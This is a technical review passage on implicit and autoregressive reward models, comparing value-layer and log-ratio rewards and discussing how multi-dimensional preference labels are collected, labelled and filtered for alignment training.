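In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One kind had a value layer at the last token, and the other used the log ratio to the starting model. Both were trained on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, and both learned to rank over 99% of those pairs correctly.

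The main test used 200 new UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses in these pairs and translated them into French and Spanish. Three other test sets contained mathematics and code. Each test set gave 18 comparisons, with three random seeds per language model. A difference of less than one percentage point counted as a tie.

| Test set | Value layer, accuracy | Log ratio, accuracy | Value layer wins | Ties | Log ratio wins |
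|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The value layer did better on chat however the text was worded, while the log ratio did as well or better on the new subjects, mathematics and code. Over the three mathematics and code sets, the log ratio averaged 72.0% against 62.1% for the value layer, an advantage as large as its disadvantage on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

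Razin and colleagues conclude that log-ratio models are less robust to changes in wording, but the chat results support this only in part. Paraphrasing lowered the two models' scores similarly, by 6.5 points for the value layer and 6.7 for the log ratio. Translation into French lowered the value layer's score by 10.7 points and the log ratio's by only 3.0. The value layer stayed ahead because it had a large lead on the original responses. Razin and colleagues attribute that lead to wording too, since new chat responses resemble the training responses in content but use different words. This is plausible, but the lead could have other causes.

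A second experiment used 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of model scored about 97% on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, the value layer scored 98.8% and the log ratio 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Because RewardBench is a separate dataset, it may differ from RewardMATH in more than wording. On code, the log ratio again scored higher, with 74.0% against the value layer's 60.4%. On chat, neither kind did better than guessing.

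In the cleanest test of wording, Razin and colleagues trained models on short replies to statements. The preferred replies agreed ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly, even for new statements. When the replies were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the value layer still ranked every pair correctly. The log ratio ranked only 2% of pairs correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had reversed the ranking.

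The choice of phrases probably contributed to this result. In training, two of the four rejected replies begin with "My" and none of the preferred ones do, but both preferred paraphrases begin with "My". A model that learned to score "My" low as a first word would get the paraphrases wrong. The paper warns about this kind of superficial cue, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

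### Why training on one response can lower the score of its paraphrase

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by following a single training step. To keep the algebra manageable, they hold the hidden states fixed and update only the final layer. In a value-layer model, the step changes the reward of a new response by

Δr(new) = c · h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where h is the hidden state at the end of each response and c is a positive number. The words of the new response matter only through its hidden state. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar hidden states, so a step that raises "yes" above "no" usually also raises "sure" above "never".

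The final layer of a log-probability model has a separate vector for each token. Suppose four one-word replies each have a probability of 0.25, and a training step raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. The new probabilities are 0.53 for "yes", 0.07 for "no", and 0.20 each for "sure" and "never". "Sure" has become less probable although it means the same as "yes", and it is still no more probable than "never".

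For longer responses, the change in log probability is a sum over all pairings of a token u in the new response with a token v in the preferred training response, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Each pairing contributes the dot product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by

ρ(u, v) = 1[u = v] − p_v(u) − p_u(v) + Σ_w p_u(w) · p_v(w)

Here 1[u = v] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and p_u and p_v are the next-token probabilities at the positions of u and v. If "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 0.5 at both positions, ρ is 0.5 for identical tokens and −0.5 for different ones. Training on "yes" then lowers the probability of "sure" as much as it raises that of "yes". This effect is strongest for synonyms because they are likely in the same places.

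A theorem covers the case where every training response is a single token. It assumes that the hidden states are fixed, that both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that gradient descent uses a small enough learning rate. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The value layer eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs would rank correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how well the hidden states capture meaning.

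In practice, training also changes the hidden states, which lets a log-probability model transfer some of what it learns to new words. The gap on chat remained in the experiments above, even though they updated all the weights.

Razin and colleagues also trained a model to answer whether a response is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This model scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback and averaged 66.6% on the three reworded sets, close to the value layer's 75.2% and 66.5%. So a reward can be a probability and still generalise well across wordings, and the weakness comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words.

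### Judging a response without being able to write it

A rival explanation is that log-ratio models have a harder task. They raise the reward of good responses by making them more probable, so they might have to learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. The training set had 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, a log-ratio model built from Pythia-1B chose the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, and the value-layer model in 98.0%. The log-ratio model produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each training and test network.

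The log-ratio model had therefore learned to judge routes without learning to write them, which refutes the rival explanation. This is possible because, by a second theorem, a log-ratio model can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β = 3, the factor is about 20, so a total probability of 10⁻¹² might rise only to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

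An ARM has a stricter task, because it has to make each correct response more probable than each incorrect one, not just raise its probability by a larger factor. Even so, it doesn't need to be able to write correct responses. If a network of ten points has one Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of the 3.6 million orderings of the points describe it (ten starting points in two directions). An ARM could make each of those 20 orderings 20 times as probable as any other and write a correct one only about 0.01% of the time.

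### How far the results apply to an ARM

Razin and colleagues tested a reward without a reference model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. It again did worse than the value layer on reworded chat and similarly or better on mathematics and code. In the same experiment, they applied a value layer to the average of all the hidden states in a response, and the gap remained. This counts against the idea that log-ratio models do worse because they depend on hidden states from the middle of a response.

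This is direct evidence about the ARM's form of reward, but it comes from one language model and uses the plain log probability as the reward, which corresponds to a training scale of β_r = 1. Xu and colleagues trained their ARMs with scales between 0.01 and 0.5, which give less weight to differences that existed before preference training.

Under the assumptions of the theorem about unseen tokens, training never changes the difference in log probability between two unseen tokens. In a log-ratio model that difference starts at zero, so accuracy stays at 50%. An ARM instead keeps the pretrained language model's ranking of the two tokens, whether that ranking is good or bad.

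Sensitivity to wording probably does less harm in guided generation than in ranking. If an ARM raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "sure", the guided model outputs "yes" more often, and the reader gets the same answer. The risk is greater when the base model's usual phrasing differs from that of the preference data. The ARM may then lower the probability of good answers because their wording is rare in that data.

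Better ranking of complete responses doesn't guarantee better guidance either. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, Xu and colleagues compared ARM guidance with ARGS, which applies a response-level reward model to partial responses. GPT-4 preferred the ARM-guided response in 65% of cases and the ARGS response in 26%. A response-level model does better when it can choose among finished texts. ARM guidance still won direct comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that picked the best of 16 responses. But picking the best of 16 had the higher length-corrected win rate when each method's responses were compared with GPT-4's.

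### Data requirements and the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning

The ranking gap also appears with much more training data. Nikulkov trained both kinds of model on roughly 70,000 pairs. On complete responses, the log ratio was 5.7 points less accurate than the value layer with a 0.6-billion-parameter model (78.2% against 83.9%) and 10.9 points less accurate with a 32-billion-parameter model (82.6% against 93.5%).

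The order reversed on the first halves of responses, where the log ratio picked the better response in 74% to 80% of pairs, against 60% at best for the value layer with standard training. This is encouraging for ARMs, since guidance always works from partial text. With Nikulkov's extra loss terms, the value layer did much better than the log ratio for three of the seven language models, the same for one, and worse for the other three.

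*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why log-probability rewards might need more data. A value-layer model only has to learn the reward, whereas a log-probability model's token scores also include the value of everything that could follow. That value can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses, in which the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features. They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward differences between paired responses. With n pairs, a value-layer model can reach an error of order k log d/n, while a DPO model can't get below order d/n. They cite measurements in which k was 4.2% to 7.5% of d in a reward model with frozen features. At those values, and with d = 4,096, a typical hidden-state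 size, the DPO model would need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many pairs as the value-layer model for the same error, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary training. It fixes the weights for the second token at their true values, and the value-layer estimator has to find the best set of k features, which is generally impractical when d is large. For a practical estimator, the guaranteed error is of order √(k log d/n). But the lower limit for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², where √(k log d/n) is larger than d/n. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the practical estimator has an advantage over DPO.

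Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 Large on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the value layer outperformed the log ratio on both kinds of label as the number of pairs fell. This matters for ARMs trained on one preference dimension at a time, because datasets with separate labels are often small.

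The paper's other results compare DPO with training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, assuming unlimited data. If the networks can represent both the true reward and the best language model, the two methods do equally well. If they can represent only the true reward, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO, because it finds the best language model available for the correct reward. If they can represent only the best language model, DPO does at least as well, because it avoids the faulty reward model. If they can represent neither, either method can do better.

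An ARM doesn't train the model that writes the text, so these rankings don't apply to it directly. But a network large enough to represent a reward with a value layer may be too small to represent it as an ARM. The proof that every reward has a log-probability form doesn't rule this out, because it allows any probability distribution, not just those a given network can represent.

### Evidence that individual token scores are right

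The first evidence for individual token scores came from examples hand-picked by Xu and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues, in which the scores highlighted sensible words.

Other examples are less favourable to DPO's token scores. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, looked at these scores for answers to three prompts. DPO gave positive scores to two wrong answers, one of them a miscount of dogs, and did not give a positive score to a correct answer of 4. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents one pair of responses in which its method scored the decisive words, such as "descending order", higher than DPO did. Both papers use these examples to promote an alternative to DPO, just as the earlier examples were used to promote the methods they illustrated.

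Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative results on token scores and know of no benchmark for them, but one of their experiments provides indirect evidence. T-REG adds a training term that pulls the model's token scores towards a second set, which normally comes from prompting the model to make its answer better or worse. When that set came from a DPO model instead, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 49.8%, compared with 50.8% for the prompted scores and 47.0% for plain DPO. On Arena-Hard the figures were 36.9%, 40.3% and 35.9%. DPO's token scores therefore contained some useful information, but less than the prompted ones.

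Later measurements used ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score is high only if a model both finds the errors and recognises error-free solutions. In Nikulkov's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models trained without step labels, a log-ratio model trained with the DPO loss scored 43.2, and a value layer with the extra loss terms scored 44.9. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3. The log-ratio model scored much higher on school-level problems (72.1) than on olympiad problems (28.0).

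In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found lower F1 scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 27.8 for the DPO loss and 25.4 for a version trained on whether each final answer was correct. They argue that the token scores are unreliable because both losses constrain only the total for a finished response. Their method keeps the log ratio but trains the average score up to every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct. This raised F1 to 39.1, which suggests that much of the error comes from the training target rather than the log ratio. The method needs labels for right and wrong answers, which preference pairs don't provide.

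Step scores are also an easier test than token scores, because a step contains many tokens and their errors can partly cancel. ProcessBench covers only existing text, whereas guidance depends on the scores of every candidate for the next token. Gao and colleagues came closer to testing candidate scores by using those of likely but unchosen tokens in reinforcement learning. This brought limited gains with the earlier log-ratio rewards, and raised average accuracy on reasoning problems from 16.3% to 16.7% with their own reward model.

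## How pairs are labelled for each preference dimension

An ARM for helpfulness and an ARM for harmlessness can have the same architecture, loss and starting weights. The labels on their training pairs determine which dimension each one models. These labels come from people or from existing reward models.

### One dataset for each dimension

Lin and colleagues write a dataset with k preference dimensions as

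D = {(x, y¹, y², z₁, …, z_k)}

Each entry has a prompt x, two responses y¹ and y², and k labels, where z_i shows which response is better on dimension i. Keeping one label and dropping the others gives the training set for a single dimension:

D_i = {(x, y¹, y², z_i)}

The sets D₁ to D_k contain the same text and differ only in their labels. A pair with the same label on two dimensions therefore contributes the same loss term to both ARMs. If the ARMs start from the same weights and process the pairs in the same order, only pairs with opposite labels can make them different. For example, if the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict in 20% of 8,000 pairs, any difference between the two ARMs comes from those 1,600 pairs.

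Other datasets have separate prompts for each dimension. The ARMs are then trained on different topics as well as different labels, and we can't tell from the data which of these causes a difference in their scores.

### Two labels for the same pair

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for each pair. The paper *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 answers. PKU-Alignment, which publishes the dataset, lists 83,400 entries in the main preference set and 81,100 in another set with a single overall label.

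Language models wrote 78% of the prompts, following instructions to produce requests that break a safety guideline. Models from the Llama family wrote the answers. Then 28 annotators labelled the answers in two stages, with suggested labels and explanations from GPT-4. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 19 categories of harm. Then they compared two answers to the same prompt, with the safety labels attached, and chose the more helpful one and, separately, the less harmful one.

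The instructions for helpfulness put accuracy first, followed by relevant information, brevity and doing what the user asked. Annotators judge safety separately. The guidelines give the example of bomb-making instructions, which would be more dangerous if they were accurate, informative and exactly what the user requested.

Ji, Hong and colleagues compared the judgements of GPT-4, the annotators, quality inspectors, project managers and researchers. Any two agreed in 82% to 88% of cases. But the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence that the labels are right.

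These figures may also be too high for the data used to train ARMs. Lin et al. and Xie et al. used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, an earlier release with about 10,000 pairs. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from a related project, reports that annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, where guessing would give 50%. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, these agreement rates mean that each is right about 81% of the time on helpfulness and 79% on safety.

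When annotators gave one overall label instead, they agreed in only 61.7% of cases, which corresponds to about 74% accuracy. Separate questions are apparently easier to answer consistently because annotators don't have to weigh safety against helpfulness.

Separate labels may also lead to better language models. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained Alpaca3-8B with each kind of label and compared the results with the original model. The win rate on helpfulness was 87.8% with separate labels and 82.5% with overall labels, and the win rate on harmlessness was 92.5% and 86.8%, respectively. But the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the labels may explain only part of the gain.

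### Separate prompts for each dimension

Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 160,000 annotated examples in two parts, with different conversations in each. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers produced the helpfulness part by holding open-ended conversations with a language model and picking the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so the reply they didn't pick is labelled as preferred.

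Each pair has a label for only one dimension, so the human labels can't show how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They also leave a gap in each ARM's training. If refusals win nearly every comparison in the harmlessness part, an ARM can fit these labels by raising the probability of "I'm sorry" after any prompt, because the part contains few ordinary requests for which a refusal would be no safer than an answer. The helpfulness ARM trains on few pairs comparing the usefulness of two answers to a dangerous request. When both ARMs guide the base model, most prompts are of a kind that was rare in one ARM's training data.

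### Turning ratings into pairs

A third way to collect labels is to rate each response on a scale. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, with two responses to each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the first three differed widely on helpfulness.

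The table shows how well the annotators agreed and how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness. The measure of agreement, weighted Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It weights a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness | Estimated share of pairs ordered differently from helpfulness |
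|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 0% |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 48% |

The last column is a rough estimate, arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. It assumes that rating differences within pairs follow a normal distribution with the same correlation as the individual ratings, and it ignores ties. By this estimate, the helpfulness and correctness labels agree on nearly nine pairs in ten, so training a separate ARM for each would add little over training one.

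The agreement figures partly reflect which annotators and responses were kept. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 as Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators. It reached 0.79 only after they dropped responses on which the annotators still differed by more than two points.

An ARM is trained on preference pairs, so ratings must first be converted. For DPO training, Wang and colleagues labelled the response with the higher helpfulness rating as preferred and discarded ties. This left 7,221 of roughly 10,150 training pairs, so about 29% were ties. A developer could do the same for each of the five attributes to get five datasets with mostly the same text.

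For verbosity and complexity, the developer also has to decide which end of the scale is better. An ARM trained to prefer the wordier response can't be used to produce short answers, because the weights in a preference vector can't be negative. A target in the middle of the scale is even harder to encode in pairs. When Wang and colleagues used the ratings to control a language model directly, they got better results with a requested verbosity of 2 than with the maximum of 4. To encode that target in pairs, the developer has to label the response rated closer to 2 as preferred.

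### Labels from oracle reward models

Lin and colleagues wanted to steer a model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The HH-RLHF dataset has only one human label per pair, and none for humour. They drew 10,000 training examples from both parts of the dataset and scored the responses with three publicly available reward models, one for each dimension. Reward models used this way are called oracles, although they make mistakes.

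Comparing the two scores on each dimension gives every pair a complete set of labels. This largely removes the link between topic and dimension, because all three ARMs can learn from the same conversations. It is also much cheaper than hiring annotators. But a label shows only which response the oracle scores higher, and some dimensions hardly apply to some pairs. If two answers about a tax form contain no jokes, the humour label probably depends on small differences in tone.

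It is less clear which labels Lin and colleagues trained on in their safety experiment. PKU-SafeRLHF-10K has human labels for both dimensions, but the researchers also scored the responses with two oracles, and their appendix doesn't specify which source supplied the training labels. Their description fits training on human labels and testing with oracle scores, but it doesn't rule out using oracle labels for both.

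Xie and colleagues define the labels more explicitly. Oracles score both responses, and the scores determine the label on every dimension. But their description of the safety experiment also mentions the dataset's human labels, and their appendix doesn't explain how these were combined with the oracle scores. They must have used oracle scores for at least some labels, because their method also needs an overall label, which the human labels can't provide.

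Both papers take their safety oracles from the project behind *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset with 361,903 pairs of expert comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of the same researchers created PKU-SafeRLHF, so the oracles may have been trained on some of the pairs they later scored. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) also uses the same two datasets with oracles for the same dimensions.

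### Training and testing with the same oracle

In these experiments, the same oracles that provide the training labels also score the finished text. This makes the test circular, because an ARM that learns an oracle's mistakes is scored favorably for reproducing them.

Suppose a helpfulness oracle gives an extra point to any answer with a numbered list. When two answers are otherwise about equally good, the one with the list is labelled as more helpful, and the ARM learns to favour lists. The guided model then writes more lists, and the oracle gives those answers the extra point too, so the reported helpfulness rises even if readers find the answers no more useful.

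The circularity is less of a problem when comparing methods. If GenARM, PARM and UniARM all train on labels from the same oracle, the test measures how well each one transfers that oracle's preferences to the base model, which is a reasonable test of the algorithms. It doesn't establish that people would prefer the winning method's text, since the winner might just be better at reproducing the oracle's mistakes.

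Training on human labels would make the test more independent, but not fully independent if the oracle had learned from the same labels. A stronger test would use human judges or a reward model trained on other data.

Some evidence suggests that oracles of this kind track human judgement. Ji, Hong and colleagues found that the scores from their own helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked responses in nearly the same order as people did. The harmlessness model's zero point also fell where human graders drew the line between safe and unsafe. But they tested answers that various language models had written without guidance from these scores. Guidance pushes text towards high scores, including mistaken ones.

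### One overall label for each preference vector

Xie and colleagues use the oracle scores to build one more dataset, D_α, whose label depends on the preference vector. Write s_i for the oracle's score on dimension i. The overall difference between the two responses is

g_α = Σ_i α_i · (s_i(x, y¹) − s_i(x, y²))

The overall label z_α marks the first response as preferred if g_α is positive and the second if g_α is negative. UniARM's training uses these labels in an additional loss term.

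For example, suppose the first response scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on harmlessness. With a weight of α on helpfulness and 1 − α on harmlessness, the overall difference is

2α − (1 − α) = 3α − 1

The difference is zero when the helpfulness weight α is one third. At α = 0.3 it is −0.1, so the second response is preferred, and at α = 0.4 it is 0.2, so the first is preferred. The text and the individual labels are the same in both cases.

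With two dimensions, changing the weights can change the overall label only for pairs whose individual labels conflict. The weight at which the label changes depends on the sizes of the gaps, so the human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are not enough to calculate it. Treating every gap as 1 would make the label change at a weight of one half for every such pair.

The overall label also depends on the scale of each oracle's scores. Xie and colleagues report scores for answers to a question about vandalising a classroom. UniARM's most permissive answer scored 14.38 on helpfulness and −44.25 on harmlessness, while its answer with all the weight on harmlessness scored −1.68 and 18.13. The answers therefore differ by about 16 on helpfulness and 62 on harmlessness. If the formula uses raw scores, the permissive answer is preferred only when the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.80. With equal weights,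 labels on pairs like this one would mostly follow harmlessness. Dividing each oracle's scores by their standard deviation would reduce the imbalance, but the paper's definition of the overall label doesn't include this step.

### What a binary label leaves out

Such a label has only two values, so a response that scores 0.1 points higher than its alternative gets the same label as one that scores 10 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.1-point gap gives the higher-scoring response only a 52.5% chance of being preferred.

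Knox and colleagues point out that random errors by human judges carry some information about the size of the gap between two scores. An oracle that always prefers the higher score makes no such errors, so the loss for a pair keeps falling as the ARM's margin grows, however small the oracle's gap was. The ARM can still learn something about gap sizes indirectly, from similar pairs with opposite labels.

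A developer with oracle scores could avoid this by training on the probability instead of a definite label. Write m for the ARM's scaled margin and p = σ(gap) for the oracle's probability that the first response wins. The loss

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

is lowest when m equals the oracle's gap. This works only if the oracle's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Ties are also a problem because the ARM loss requires a winner for every pair. The label definitions used by Lin and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues count a tie as a win for the second response. Exact ties are rare with oracle scores, which have decimals, but common with ratings from 0 to 4. Applying the same rule to HelpSteer2 would give an arbitrary winner to 29% of the training pairs.

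Binary labels also discard uncertainty. When three annotators vote, a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. The crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF indicated how strongly they preferred one reply, and a binary label omits this.

A preference label does not show whether either response is acceptable. In one pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, both answers explain how to break into a government database. The annotators judged one more helpful and the other less harmful, but they marked both as unsafe. The ARM loss does not use the unsafe marks.

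### When a general impression affects every label

Even when annotators answer a separate question for each dimension, their judgment on one may affect their answer on another. For example, an annotator who dislikes a response because it is dangerous may also rate it as less helpful. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

Another pair from PKU-SafeRLHF may be an example of a halo effect. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer gives a method, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The annotators preferred the second answer on both dimensions, although the first is closer to what the user asked for. They may have judged the first less helpful because its method wouldn't work, since the guidelines put accuracy first. But they could see the safety labels when they judged helpfulness, which makes a halo effect more likely.

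*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a dataset with images as well as text, tries to prevent this by instructing annotators to ignore safety and moral concerns when rating helpfulness and to give a bare refusal a score of zero. Under these instructions, a detailed answer should score well even if it raises ethical concerns.

High correlations are hard to interpret for the same reason. In HelpSteer2, the same people rated helpfulness and correctness, so the correlation of 0.94 could come partly from their general impression of each response. It could also be real, because a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent, so factual accuracy has more influence on helpfulness. Having different people rate each attribute would help separate the two explanations.

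A halo effect is especially harmful to ARMs because it removes conflicts between labels. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness truly conflict in 30% of pairs, and the annotators' general impression reverses the helpfulness label in a third of these. The labels then conflict in only 20% of pairs, so the two ARMs have less data to learn the difference from. The helpfulness ARM also learns to favour refusals, so a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness still gets some. Replacing the annotators with an oracle doesn't solve this if the oracle learned from labels with the same bias.

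## Choosing which pairs to train on

GenARM, PARM and UniARM train on all of a dimension's available pairs or a random sample of them, without selecting for quality. Other papers propose selection rules, but these partly conflict, because the pairs that one method selects as difficult are often those that another would discard as mislabelled. None of the selection experiments below trained an ARM. Most trained a language model that generates text, usually with DPO, and a few trained other kinds of reward model.

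### Keeping the pairs on which all dimensions agree

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response has the higher reward on every dimension j:

r_j(x, y_w) > r_j(x, y_l) for all j

The gradients explain the rule. Let v be the direction in weight space that raises the log probability of one response relative to the other. If the helpfulness and harmlessness labels agree, both losses push the weights along v. If the labels conflict, one loss pushes along v and the other along −v, so progress on one dimension undoes progress on the other.

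The published version of the work, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), tested this by training a Llama 3 model for harmlessness with DPO, then training it further on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of harmless answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the win rate compares the model's helpfulness with its helpfulness before any preference training.

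| Helpfulness pairs used | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs that agree with harmlessness | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Only pairs that don't | 43.1% | 74.1% |

Training on the agreeing pairs preserved harmlessness but raised the helpfulness win rate by only 7 points, compared with 38 points for the conflicting pairs. Xu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the agreeing subset may have been too small. Size can't be the whole explanation, because training on the conflicting pairs alone worked slightly better than training on the full dataset.

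Reward Consistency Sampling addresses this by creating new pairs instead of only discarding old ones. For each prompt, a language model writes eight more responses, which join the original two. Reward models score all ten on every dimension. The program discards every pair that violates the rule, then keeps the remaining pair with the largest score gap on the dimension being trained. With UltraFeedback prompts, this gave a harmless rate of 84.4% and a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%. It recovered most of the lost harmlessness, while helpfulness fell by about one point.

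In an ablation on HelpSteer2, choosing pairs by the largest helpfulness gap, without requiring agreement, gave a win rate of 69.6% and a harmless rate of 70.0%. Requiring agreement lowered the win rate to 62.9% and raised the harmless rate to 84.2%. That is probably a good trade for a single model that has to be both helpful and harmless, but the version without the agreement rule looks better for a model that only scores helpfulness.

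The rule can be relaxed. Xu, Tong and colleagues added back pairs that violated it slightly. When these pairs made up 10% of the data, the helpfulness win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. At 20%, the win rate reached 74.3%, but the harmless rate fell to 75.0%.

It is unclear how many pairs the strict rule removes from an existing dataset. For HelpSteer2, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the dimensions, the 2025 version gives 40% and the 2026 version 60%.

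### Measuring the degree of agreement

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, replace the yes-or-no rule with a score. They divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation, so that a model with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate. If g_j is the resulting gap between the preferred and the rejected response on dimension j, the value consistency of a pair is

VC = (g₁ + … + g_n) / (√n · √(g₁² + … + g_n²))

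This is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list of equal positive gaps. Gaps of (2, 1) give 0.95, gaps of (2, −1) give 0.32, and gaps of (1, −1) give 0. Scaling all the gaps by the same positive factor has no effect, so (0.02, 0.01) also gives 0.95, even though the two responses are practically tied.

With two dimensions, a threshold of √2/2 ≈ 0.71 keeps exactly the pairs on which both gaps are positive. The paper says this interpretation extends naturally to more dimensions, but the threshold has to rise. With three dimensions, gaps of (1, 1, −0.2) score 0.73 and pass the 0.71 threshold, although the preferred response is worse on the third dimension. To rule out every such pair with n dimensions, the threshold must be √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three. That threshold also rejects some pairs on which all three gaps are positive, such as (1, 0.1, 0.1), which scores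 0.69.

Xu, Wu and colleagues trained separate Llama 2 models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF with DPO, with and without a threshold of 0.7. Reward models scored the text:

| Model | Pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Helpfulness | Filtered | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness | All | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Harmlessness | Filtered | 1.25 | 0.71 |

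Filtering made each model somewhat worse on the dimension it was trained for but much better on the other. The full method then averages the weights of the two filtered models. The averaged model scored 2.20 for helpfulness and 0.57 for harmlessness, compared with 1.62 and −0.01 without filtering. Filtering improves the average because it brings the two models' weights closer together.

But filtering also made the two models much more alike. The difference between them fell from 3.99 points to 0.85 on helpfulness and from 3.67 to 0.59 on harmlessness. A user who moves all the weight from one model to the other therefore changes the outcome only about a fifth as much as without filtering. *VC-Soup* describes this effect as a shortening of the trade-off curve at higher thresholds.

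### Why one-dimension models need the disagreements

The original argument for agreement filtering doesn't apply to separately trained ARMs. The helpfulness ARM and the harmlessness ARM have their own weights, so training can push one along v and the other along −v without conflict. A conflict arises only when both scores guide the base model, and the preference vector is meant to resolve it.

When every pair has both labels, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, the two ARMs differ only because of the pairs whose labels conflict. Filtering out those pairs would also make the ARMs essentially the same model, so changing the preference vector would have no effect.

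Noisy labels show more precisely what the filtered model learns. Suppose the reward gaps between two responses are d₁ for helpfulness and d₂ for harmlessness, and both labels follow the Bradley–Terry model independently. Both labels favour the first response with probability σ(d₁)σ(d₂) and the second with probability σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂). Among the cases in which they agree, the first response wins with probability

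σ(d₁)σ(d₂) / (σ(d₁)σ(d₂) + σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂)) = σ(d₁ + d₂)

A helpfulness ARM trained on the filtered labels therefore learns the sum of the two rewards. If the first response is more helpful by 2 and less harmless by 3, an unfiltered helpfulness label favours it 88% of the time, but a filtered label only 27%, so the ARM would learn to prefer the less helpful response. In effect, the filter fixes the preference vector at equal weights before the user chooses one.

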